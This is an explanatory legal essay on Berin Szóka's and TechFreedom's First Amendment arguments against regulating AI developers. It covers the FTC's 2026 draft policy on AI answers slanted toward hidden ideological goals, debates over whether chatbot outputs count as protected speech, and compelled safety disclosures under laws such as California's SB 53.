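# Berin Szóka's First Amendment arguments against regulating AI models and developers

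## Who is Berin Szóka, and what has he argued about AI and free speech?

Berin Szóka is a lawyer and the president of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank in Washington, DC. He argues that the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech, limits how regulators may treat artificial intelligence, especially the answers AI systems give. The question became practical as US governments began to regulate AI. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and legislators elsewhere want to keep minors away from AI companions. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, proposed to treat hidden ideological bias in an AI system as a deception of its users. If a chatbot's answers count as speech, or if building the chatbot does, courts may strike down some of these rules, even sensible ones.

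Szóka studied economics at Duke University and law at the University of Virginia, then clerked for a federal judge in Oklahoma and practised communications law at Latham & Watkins, according to his Cato Unbound biography. He then joined the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank that closed during the financial downturn. He started TechFreedom in 2010, and told InsideSources that he did so to continue the foundation's work and take on subjects it had left aside, such as civil liberties and surveillance. He now follows internet law from Europe and is writing a doctoral thesis at Dublin City University on "the far right's global war on content moderation", according to his Tech Policy Press contributor page. His profile at the university's Brexit Institute adds that he studies how to keep laws on online content from becoming political weapons. This concern appears in most of his writing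 about AI.

TechFreedom files comments with federal agencies, submits briefs to courts, sends witnesses to Congress and runs a podcast. It describes itself as nonpartisan. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups, calls it libertarian-leaning in the profile *TechFreedom*, which puts the group's 2020 revenue at about $1.3 million and lists Google and Facebook as supporters. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, both build AI models, so they have a stake in how AI is regulated. This funding doesn't determine whether TechFreedom's legal arguments are sound, and the profile may be out of date.

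### From the FTC's powers to AI

Szóka came to AI through an older interest in the reach of the FTC's authority. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, which is broad enough to apply to almost any business. In May 2023, *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and colleagues, 2023) was already addressing the agency's open meetings.

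In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Sayyed and Jung (2025) told the Justice Department that consumer law should cover AI like any other technology. They also conceded a defence that AI companies might have wanted to use. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from liability for content that other people create, but they said it does not protect generative AI because the tool itself develops at least part of what it produces.

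They objected to inconsistency between states. Only thirty states and the District of Columbia expressly tell their courts to follow federal readings of the FTC Act. Every state also lets private citizens sue, and most allow them to recover more than they lost. Szóka and his co-authors asked Congress to displace state consumer law as it applies to AI and let state attorneys general enforce the federal ban instead. They opposed civil penalties in cases about novel practices because companies would have had no fair warning that those practices were unlawful. The concession on Section 230 fits Szóka's later free-speech argument, because a company that helps write an answer, and so cannot claim immunity as a carrier of other people's words, has a better claim to be the speaker.

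A month later Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, addressed a White House suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) might help override state AI laws. They agreed that someone should override the "intrusive and potentially destructive" ones, but said that only Congress could. The FCC regulates communications services, and in their view an AI system is no more a communications service than Netflix is. They added in a footnote that internet content providers are "speakers" with full First Amendment rights, but this passing remark is about content providers in general and hardly amounts to a theory of AI speech.

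Szóka developed the theory as the government began to focus on political bias. In *The First Amendment's red line between the expressive and commercial realms*, Szóka (2025) argued that the government may use antitrust law against the business practices of technology companies, including AI providers, but not against their editorial judgments, even in response to supposed bias. The next month President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

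Szóka and Andy Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, signed the organisation's reply, a March 2026 letter titled *Deceptive AI Policy Statement*. They pointed out that the FTC listed only thirteen consumer protection cases about AI and that none appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits, so the agency had no settled law to summarise. They added that nothing in the text of Section 5 overrides state law. Mainly, they wanted the FTC to take public comment first, especially because it had only two commissioners, both from one party. They raised the First Amendment only as one complication among several.

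After the FTC put its draft out for comment, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) responded in *Comments of TechFreedom* with the fullest free-speech argument about AI that bears Szóka's name. They argued that AI answers are mostly non-commercial speech, which the FTC may not police for accuracy or bias. They were opposing an attempt by a Republican administration to correct the politics of chatbots. Szóka's objections to the FTC do not settle whether the same reasoning works against a law about dangerous capabilities.

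### Who made which argument

Szóka's colleagues wrote much of what is treated as TechFreedom's position on AI speech. Corbin Barthold, then the group's internet policy counsel, wrote the most general defence, *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), which relies on the public's right to receive information and on editorial control, a speaker's protected right to choose what to include, exclude and emphasise. He followed it with an essay for a wider audience, *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026). Santana Boulton, the legal fellow who later signed the FTC comments with Szóka, wrote a legal primer, *Antitrust enforcement and protected speech* (Boulton, 2025), for the same journal issue as Szóka's antitrust essay.

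People other than Szóka have also often spoken publicly for TechFreedom. In September 2023, the group announced Ari Cohn, then its free speech counsel, as a Senate witness on AI and elections. Barthold represented it on *Tech check*, a podcast from the free-speech organisation FIRE, to discuss a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He, Boulton and Jung recorded TechFreedom's *AI and the First Amendment* without Szóka. By September 2026, Barthold had moved to NetChoice, a technology trade association, according to the speaker list that NetCaucus (2026) published for a Capitol Hill panel.

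Interviews or testimony in which Szóka himself addresses a particular AI bill are hard to find. The closest example is a joint letter, signed by TechFreedom, asking for a veto of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The letter is weak evidence of what Szóka, as TechFreedom's president, thinks about each point in it. TechFreedom also included a *Reason* article against the bill from the same summer in a published list of its related work, but the list doesn't name the article's author.

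The one firm link between Szóka and Barthold's theory is in the July 2026 comments, where Szóka and his co-authors cite Barthold's chapter on editorial control when they assert that developers speak through their AI systems. It is fair to say that Szóka relies on that chapter, but the views in the rest of the paper, including those on chatbots for minors and on professional advice, are Barthold's.

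| Date | Author or signatory | Subject | Szóka's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Ari Cohn | Senate testimony on AI and elections | None as witness |
| August 2024 | TechFreedom, with others | Letter asking for a veto of SB 1047 | Organisation's signature only |
| 15 September 2025 | Szóka and colleagues | State consumer law and AI | Co-author |
| 27 October 2025 | Dunstan and colleagues | The FCC and state AI laws | Co-author |
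| November 2025 | Szóka | Antitrust law and editorial judgment | Sole author |
| March 2026 | Barthold | AI outputs as protected speech | None, but he cites it in July |
| 10 March 2026 | TechFreedom | Public comment on the FTC's AI policy | Signed, with Jung |
| 28 April 2026 | Barthold | Essay on AI outputs as speech | None |
| 31 July 2026 | Szóka and colleagues | The FTC's draft on AI accuracy | Co-author |

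### The constitutional tests

The First Amendment restricts federal and state governments, not private companies. A court hearing a challenge to a law first asks whether the law burdens speech. A fire code, for example, applies to a bookshop without raising a free-speech question. If the law does burden speech, the outcome often depends on which test the court picks, so lawyers spend much of their effort arguing over the labels that determine the test.

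A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. It usually faces strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, under which the law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. A ban on chatbots that discuss politics would be content-based, because someone would have to read what a chatbot wrote to tell whether a company had broken the law. According to an article from AEI, a Washington think tank, Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) made strict scrutiny almost automatic for content-based laws. Justice Stephen Breyer thought this approach too rigid and wanted courts to ask first whether a law harms speech out of proportion to its purpose. His objection has some force for AI, since many ordinary regulations, such as the rules for medicine labels, also depend on what words mean.

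Commercial speech, which does no more than propose a transaction, has weaker First Amendment protection than most other speech. Szóka and his colleagues accept that the FTC may treat a chatbot's answer as a deceptive advertisement if it recommends a mattress because the manufacturer secretly paid for the recommendation. But a profit motive alone does not make speech commercial, and newspapers' reporting is fully protected even though they are businesses.

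Compelled speech is speech that the government forces a person or company to make. In *West Virginia Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. Courts are more lenient when the government requires a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own goods or services. They apply the Zauderer test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would pay no fee if they lost. The Court let Ohio require a warning that those clients might still owe court costs. How far the test extends beyond such warnings is less clear. Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* (2026) places disclosure rules in "an uneasy and shifting space" in First Amendment law.

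A prior restraint, such as a requirement to get a licence before publishing, blocks speech before it occurs. Texas once required union organisers to get a permit before soliciting members, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Thomas v. Collins* (1945). Barthold cites the case to support the workers' right to hear the organiser. It also shows the problem with requiring permits, which is that an official can silence a speaker before any harm has occurred.

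"Code as speech" is the argument that software can be protected expression, which some courts have accepted for source code. The argument dates from the 1990s, when the digital-rights group EFF challenged export controls on encryption software. A programmer who posts an encryption program's source code communicates a method to other programmers, even though a computer can also run the code.

### Four things a law may regulate

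"AI regulation" covers rules that bite at different points in a model's life, and the tests apply differently at each.

Some rules govern training, the process by which a developer builds a model from data. The leading example is SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarised as requiring safeguards and policies to prevent critical harms. For these rules, the threshold question of whether the First Amendment applies matters most, because training may be conduct and not speech. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), by the law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, concluded that safety limits on development generally raise no First Amendment issue. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued the opposite in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, describing programming language as protected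 speech and the bill as a prior restraint.

A developer may also release a model by publishing its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, which Lawfare reports had never happened before. Such a rule could be challenged on the grounds that code is speech and that the rule is a prior restraint, though the case is harder for weights, which no human can read, than for source code. When TechFreedom criticised draft federal guidance on open models in 2024, Jung's published objection was about policy. He said that the draft ignored the benefits of open release and did not compare the risks of open models with those of closed ones.

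The free-speech claim looks strongest against rules on outputs, because these rules regulate the words a model produces for its users and usually depend on their content. Most of Szóka's July 2026 comments are about such rules. Lawyers still disagree about how much of a chatbot is expression. At the NetCaucus panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do in creating a chatbot is expressive, but she rejected both the view that everything is speech and the view that nothing is.

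Disclosure rules require developers to speak about their models, not to change them. SB 53, California's 2025 law, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The FTC's draft would let companies avoid liability by announcing that their systems put other goals ahead of the user's request, which Szóka and his co-authors attacked as compelled speech. In both cases, much depends on whether a court sees the disclosure as a factual statement about a product, which would bring in the lenient Zauderer test, or as a confession on a matter of opinion.

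A single bill can do several of these things. The earlier version of SB 1047 would have regulated how developers trained their models and required them to certify compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, removed the office and the perjury penalty in August 2024 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). If the earlier version had become law, a court could have upheld the safety duties but struck down the certification requirement.

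## Are an AI model's answers the protected speech of its developer?

### What the FTC proposed

On 1 July 2026 the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comment on a draft policy about AI systems with hidden aims. They reason that AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow, and that consumers believe them. On this theory, a company that quietly trains its model to serve some other goal violates the ban on deception in Section 5 of the FTC Act. In the FTC (2026) announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson called the problem "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

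According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC objects to some wrong answers but not to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because the technology is imperfect.

The draft carries out President Trump's executive order of December 2025, and its main target is Colorado. The state replaced its original AI law in May 2026 with a lighter one focused on disclosure, as Arnold & Porter explained in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The FTC still thinks a developer might skew its model's answers to avoid liability for discrimination under the new law. If so, complying with Colorado's law would be no defence to a federal deception charge, and federal law would override the state's where the two conflict.

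Comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. At the end of August its Federal Register entry still showed no effective date, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final statement would not bind anyone, though companies would learn from it whom the FTC means to sue. The threat is somewhat abstract for now, since all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner noted in *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026).

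### The reply from Szóka and his co-authors

Szóka, Jung and Boulton begin by claiming that when an AI system answers a question, its developer is speaking. They give this claim one sentence, although the rest of their argument depends on it.

They then argue that most of this speech is non-commercial and that the FTC has long accepted that it can police only commercial speech. In 2023 the agency acknowledged that it could not act against people who use fake followers for vanity. Its 2024 rule against impersonation excluded political and other non-commercial speech. They add that speech cannot be commercial unless the speaker has an economic motive, and fault the FTC for calling a company's motives irrelevant.

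They cite *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) on motive. In that case, the Supreme Court treated a contraceptive maker's pamphlets as commercial speech because of a combination of features: the pamphlets were advertisements, they mentioned a product, and the company had an economic reason to mail them. The Court said the economic reason alone would not have been enough. This supports the claim that a profit motive is not sufficient to make speech commercial, but it is much weaker support for the claim that one is necessary.

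A former colleague, Bilal Sayyed, disagrees with them here. Sayyed once ran the FTC's policy planning office and co-wrote TechFreedom's 2025 comments with Szóka. In a separate filing made in a personal capacity, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) called it well settled that motive doesn't affect liability for deception. The two positions may be compatible, because a company's reason for making a statement doesn't determine whether it misleads people but might affect whether it counts as commercial speech.

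Szóka and his co-authors do not claim that AI developers are exempt from consumer law. They quote *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), which held that publishers must obey laws on business practices. The FTC could presumably sue a developer that tricked people into a subscription, as it sued encyclopaedia publishers over their sales methods. But Szóka and his co-authors think the FTC could not judge a model's answers for accuracy or balance.

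The FTC could respond that it only wants to hold companies to their own promises. Szóka and his co-authors reply that the agency "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". To show that xAI broke its promise of a "truth-seeking" chatbot, for example, officials would need an approved version of the truth to compare with the chatbot's answers.

They also make two objections from ordinary consumer law. The first is that much of the marketing the FTC quotes is puffery, meaning vague boasts that no reasonable buyer takes literally. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court dismissed on this ground a claim that YouTube had failed to live up to its lofty statements about free speech. The second is that the FTC has weak evidence of what consumers expect. Anthropic found that 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations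 with its model Claude, and the FTC inferred that the rest trusted the system to serve their objectives, but they may simply have been busy. Sayyed makes both objections too, and a court that accepted either could reject an FTC case without deciding whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

### How well the precedents fit

The comparison with encyclopaedias has good historical support. The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy, fairness and freedom from political or religious bias, a bolder promise than most AI companies make. According to Szóka and his co-authors, the FTC pursued encyclopaedia publishers over how they sold their books, but never over whether the articles were objective. The FTC's restraint, however, doesn't have the legal force of a court ruling. A hidden slant is also harder to find in a chatbot, which writes each answer for one person, than in an encyclopaedia,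 where critics can inspect the same article that every customer reads.

The FTC's handling of Fox News is a closer comparison. In 2004 the activist group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate the channel's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the agency's Republican chairman, declined because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. The FTC would face the same difficulty if it tried to decide whether a chatbot was balanced on immigration. But Muris was explaining a decision not to act, and his statement does not bind his successors or the courts. The FTC's new theory also differs from the complaint about the slogan because it concerns a secret instruction built into a product. Investigators might be able to prove that such an instruction exists by reading a company's internal documents.

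In two cases about health books, the FTC policed the advertising. In *Rodale Press* (1967), it challenged advertisements suggesting that readers of *The Health Finder* could prevent most diseases, but it did not challenge the book's contents. In *FTC v. Agora Financial*, a federal trial court considered a guide that offered a method for treating type 2 diabetes. The court refused to make the publisher prove that the method worked, leaving that to debate among medical professionals, but it found two of the advertising claims actionable. One was that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was about diet. The other was that science had proved the method could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although there was no evidence of any such testing.

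Szóka and his co-authors treat both cases as narrow exceptions for easily disproved claims that affect public health. They are right that "truth-seeking" is very different from "proven in 28 days". But the cases also show that a court can separate an advertisement from the protected work it advertises, which helps the FTC whenever a developer makes a specific false claim about its model.

Their most important precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had passed laws that forced large social media platforms to carry posts they would have removed. The Supreme Court said that a platform exercises editorial judgment when it decides what to show in its main feed, and that the government may not "un-bias" private expression to suit its own idea of balance. It then sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full scope. Barthold acknowledges that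 the passage on feeds was not strictly necessary to that result, although a majority joined it to guide the lower courts.

*Moody* fits the FTC's proposal imperfectly. A feed arranges posts that people wrote, while a chatbot produces new text. Texas also imposed its own preference on the platforms, whereas the FTC says it is enforcing the companies' promises. Szóka and his co-authors say this second difference does not matter, but their explanation covers only promises too vague to test.

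The FTC's choice of examples makes *Moody* more relevant. As Sayyed points out, its examples of bad steering all concern left-wing aims such as "equity", while a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Yet an undisclosed safety rule can also steer a user away from what she asked for. The selection suggests that the government is correcting a viewpoint, which *Moody* forbids. Critics from different political camps agree. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *The Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), objected to judging accuracy by viewpoint. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that companies would adjust their models to suit whichever administration held power.

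### A paid recommendation and a slanted answer

A chatbot's answer about tax can be compared with the mattress recommendation that a manufacturer secretly paid for. A user asks whether Congress should raise the top income tax rate, and the chatbot gives a one-sided argument for it, because the developer's managers favour higher taxes and trained it accordingly.

The FTC could prove the mattress case with a contract and a missing disclosure, without judging the quality of the mattress. It has told search engines since at least 2013 to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones, and a chatbot's paid recommendation is much the same. In the tax case, an official would have to decide how much a fair answer should say about growth, public debt and inequality. People disagree about this partly because they disagree about tax, so the official would be taking a side.

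In his essay on antitrust law, Szóka explains why a profit motive alone does not settle whether an activity is protected. A developer might profit from a slanted answer about tax if its customers like the slant. Szóka looks at whether the activity is expressive. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), a newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. The government could stop this because the newspaper was trying to destroy a competitor and did not care what the advertisements said. Szóka argues that the First Amendment would have protected local businesses if they had boycotted the station because they objected to racist programmes, even if the boycott also helped them commercially. He wants courts to resolve doubts about mixed motives in favour of protection.

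The essay is mainly about antitrust and mentions AI providers only in passing. Szóka concedes that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on what falls outside expression. Some judges may draw the line elsewhere. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) criticised a federal appeals court's ruling on app stores because, under the court's theory, trading data for access to speech could make almost any online service commercial. If other courts adopted that theory, the claim that most AI answers are non-commercial would be harder to defend.

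A variation on the tax example is harder for Szóka. If the developer advertised, "We have never trained our model to favour a position on taxation", and an internal memo showed that it had, the FTC could prove the advertisement false without forming any opinion about taxation. This resembles the diet claim in *Agora*, except that it poses no health risk. Sayyed would reserve the FTC's theory for facts of this kind, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it claimed to use. The argument that enforcing a promise of objectivity means judging objectivity is persuasive for vague promises, but it does not cover a plain lie about how a company built its product.

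Szóka and his co-authors would rather rely on competition, since customers can ask several chatbots the same question and compare the answers. That works if customers can see the slant. In discussing a related legal test, Sayyed notes that alternatives are not enough when a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect.

### Barthold's two grounds for protection

The July comments assume that developers speak through their models, while Barthold argues that they do. A developer chooses the training data, sets the training objectives and decides what the model should refuse. Barthold compares these choices to those of a newspaper editor or a parade organiser. In early 2024 Google's image generator produced historically absurd pictures, such as Asian Vikings, and the public blamed Google, which then changed the system. Barthold takes this as a sign that people already see AI outputs as the company's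 expression. The public reaction may only show that people hold a company responsible for what its product does, as they would a carmaker for faulty brakes.

His other argument, which he considers stronger, rests on the public's right to receive information. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law that let the post office withhold a Chinese communist magazine until the addressee, Corliss Lamont, returned a card confirming that he wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened Lamont's right to read. On this view, a reader's freedom does not depend on who or what produced the text, so the developer does not have to be a speaker for the argument to apply.

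Barthold acknowledges the objection that humans still wrote the magazine, and that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the other half of someone's right to speak. He answers that the Court has also treated access to information as valuable in itself. In their filing, Szóka and his co-authors rely only on editorial control, which Barthold considers the weaker argument.

### The case that nobody is speaking

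Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, rejects the editorial theory in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that a chatbot's answer communicates no message from anyone with First Amendment rights. Developers build these systems to say almost anything, including things they have never thought about or would reject. The rules that produce an answer come from training rather than from the developers, who cannot reliably predict the result. Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not the parents' speech. The AI has no constitutional rights, and a corporation has speech rights only through the people behind it.

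Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to listening to a speaker who has no rights, and to using a tool to make one's own speech. But courts would judge laws restricting these activities by more lenient tests, which he wants because he fears that laws against AI-assisted bioterrorism or cyberattacks would struggle to survive strict scrutiny. He and Barthold agree that listeners' interests deserve protection, but disagree about how much when the speaker has no rights.

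Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, propose a stricter rule, under which words are speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. The output of traditional software can meet this test because a programmer wrote the rules the software follows. Machine learning systems derive their own rules from data and work by estimating probabilities, so their makers can never be certain what they will produce, and their output fails the test. Austin and Levy mostly discuss how platforms rank and remove posts, but their reasoning extends to chatbots. Barthold doesn't discuss their article, but answers this kind of test with the example of the painter Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where each drop of paint would land. Austin and Levy could reply that Pollock at least saw the canvas before he showed it to anyone.

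To prove deception under its proposal, the FTC must show that a developer deliberately steered its model towards an ideological goal. It must therefore allege that people at the company had a message and found a way to deliver it, which Salib says is missing from most outputs. This makes the tax answer above a better candidate for protected speech than a routine answer about plumbing. Szóka could lose the general argument about chatbots and still have a good defence in the cases the FTC most wants to bring. Under Austin and Levy's test, such answers would still be unprotected, because even a developer who wanted a slanted answer would not know its words in advance.

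### What judges have said

In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform uses a large language model to decide which posts are hateful. She left the question open, and she was asking about removing posts, not about writing answers. Szóka's essay sets her opinion aside in a footnote as speculation with no bearing on competition law. That was reasonable in an article about antitrust, but the July 2026 comments don't address her opinion either.

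A federal judge in Florida relied on Barrett's question a year later. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, took his own life. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Other courts need not follow her ruling, which was a trial judge's preliminary decision, and the case settled before an appeals court reviewed it.

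Barthold thinks the human choices made while building and training a model are enough, and that Conway was wrong to look for one behind the output itself. He cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade even though they let in almost everyone and did not edit what the marchers said. *Hurley* doesn't quite settle this, because the marchers were people with messages of their own.

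Later decisions have not resolved the question. Barthold lists two other 2025 rulings that drew on Barrett's opinion, one from the Ninth Circuit and one from a North Carolina trial court, but both concern social media. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court held that a Colorado law restricting what licensed counsellors may say in talk therapy regulated speech based on viewpoint. Sayyed reads the decision to mean that a law's label does not determine whether it regulates speech, so the FTC cannot win just by calling its policy consumer protection. The Court also repeated that fraud is one of the few traditional categories in which content-based rules do not automatically face strict scrutiny. But the case concerned human counsellors, and the Court did not address who is speaking when an AI model answers.

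### Starting from the user

The law professor Cass Sunstein offered a way around that question in a 2023 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*. In a passage that Salib quotes, Sunstein imagines a person who uses AI to produce material that the government then forbids anyone to create or use. The government is regulating a person, so it does not matter that a machine generated the material. This is a middle position because the AI needs no rights of its own and the user keeps the ordinary ones. Salib objects that users ask a chatbot for something they have not already thought of, so the answer is no more their speech than a friend's reply would be. That objection is weaker when a user directs the AI to draft a leaflet and then publishes it, and it does not address the user's interest in reading the answer.

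Users' rights would be a strong argument against a law that banned chatbots from discussing tax policy, since the law would deny people something they had asked to read. They are a weaker argument against the FTC, because a person who receives a secretly slanted answer has an interest in knowing about the slant, which a rule against hiding it might serve. Users could object later if fear of an investigation led developers to stop their chatbots from giving direct answers about tax.

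## Can the state make AI developers disclose safety information?

Under the FTC's draft, a developer could avoid a deception charge by telling users about its model's slant. In Part IV of their July 2026 comments, Szóka, Jung and Boulton reply that such a disclaimer is compelled speech and so "a different kind of First Amendment problem". California and New York also require AI developers to publish information, though about safety rather than political bias, so the objection could matter beyond the FTC.

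### The case against the FTC's disclaimers

Their main authority is *Barnette*, the flag-salute case, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics". Suppose a developer trains its chatbot to avoid ethnic stereotypes because it thinks this improves the answers. The FTC might think this makes the answers less accurate and expect the company to warn users that the system isn't designed to give the best possible answer. The company would then be stating an opinion about its own work that it doesn't hold. In a TechFreedom press release, Szóka said that forcing companies to "disparage their own offerings" would be a clear constitutional overreach.

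Courts let governments require some disclosures from businesses. Szóka and his co-authors respond by citing *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because abortion is a controversial topic. Szóka and his co-authors, who don't mention *Zauderer* by name, say that political bias in AI is controversial too, and cite the White House's interest in it as evidence. This is a weak way to measure controversy, because a government could then lose its power to require a disclosure just by caring about the subject. Their argument that the disclaimer is a statement of opinion is stronger, since the *Zauderer* test covers only facts.

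The FTC could reply that *Zauderer* involved correcting a misleading advertisement. If a developer advertised a neutral model after training it to favour higher taxes, the FTC might ask it to say, "We trained this model to favour higher taxes." That disclaimer is factual and doesn't concede that the answers are worse. Part IV doesn't discuss a disclaimer worded this way.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF also call the disclaimer compelled speech, a "profession of belief". They cite *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), in which a federal appeals court objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself". They add that the disclaimer's vagueness compounds the draft's other faults. The FTC doesn't say what a sufficient disclaimer would contain, only that it must become more prominent the further a system departs from what users expect. A cautious developer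 would probably change its model to avoid the risk.

But they support other kinds of disclosure. They suggest that the government might lawfully require model cards, which list technical facts about a model much as a nutrition label does for food. It might also require developers to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything. A system prompt already exists, so publishing it doesn't require a developer to take a position on anything. They are more doubtful about mandatory benchmark scores, because researchers still disagree about what many benchmarks measure. Szóka and his co-authors don't propose any other kinds of disclosure.

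### What TechFreedom has said about disclosure laws

Neither Szóka nor TechFreedom appears to have made a free-speech argument against SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports. TechFreedom did oppose New York's RAISE Act, a similar law covering the most capable AI systems. In May 2025 it signed a joint letter, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*, with NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and several other groups. They objected to annual audits, to the burden on start-ups and to making developers liable for what other people do with their models, but did not mention the First Amendment.

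NetChoice raised it separately a month later, when Hedger (2025) told Governor Kathy Hochul in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill would compel speech by making companies describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm". He relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. TechFreedom (2024) had filed a brief in that case, written by Barthold, but it attacked only the challenged law's rule on estimating users' ages, not the reports the law required from companies.

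TechFreedom attacked a disclosure rule more broadly later in 2024, when the FCC proposed that political advertisements disclose their use of AI. In its reply comments, TechFreedom argued that singling out political advertisements triggers heightened scrutiny. That objection wouldn't apply to a rule requiring developers to report on a model's safety tests.

Extending Part IV to safety laws is therefore an inference from Szóka's reasoning, and he might not accept it. The extension would have one advantage over his argument about chatbots, because it would not depend on whether a machine's output is speech. Employees write a safety framework, and the company publishes it under its own name. For the same reason, the best-known academic defence of AI safety laws, a 2024 paper by Salib and colleagues, is of little help here. They argued that model weights and outputs usually express no human message.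 They also defended a provision of SB 1047 that let developers certify their models as reasonably safe, but did not address whether the certificate was compelled speech.

*NIFLA* also contains a passage that supports safety laws. Szóka and his co-authors quote the Court's statement that it was not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". The Court's sentence also covers "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". A state could argue that an AI safety report is a modern version of such a warning, although the words "long considered" make that argument harder for a new kind of report.

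### How courts test a compelled report

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says that a court first asks whether the required disclosure is commercial speech. If it isn't, strict scrutiny usually applies and the law will probably fail. If it is, the court must choose between the Zauderer test, which most disclosure laws survive, and the stricter *Central Hudson* (1980) test, often called intermediate scrutiny. The stricter test requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

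Since *NIFLA*, courts have disagreed about what makes a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. People disputed the danger, but the court said the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. Courts later ruled against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. AI safety laws would be harder to defend under this later approach, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

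In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that two California reporting laws did not regulate commercial speech. One of them, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies speak about "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", but it suggested that the state could make companies disclose the moderation policies they already had.

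*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned reports on the risks that online services pose to children. The court said the reports required businesses to "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. California stressed that the reports would go only to the attorney general and stay confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment applied anyway, so a state can't avoid a compelled-speech challenge just by keeping the reports secret.

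A more recent decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, may be a closer guide for AI because it concerned business risks rather than online content. On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws and allowed the state to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority called these reports commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's own conduct and matter to investors. It applied intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the Zauderer test was available.

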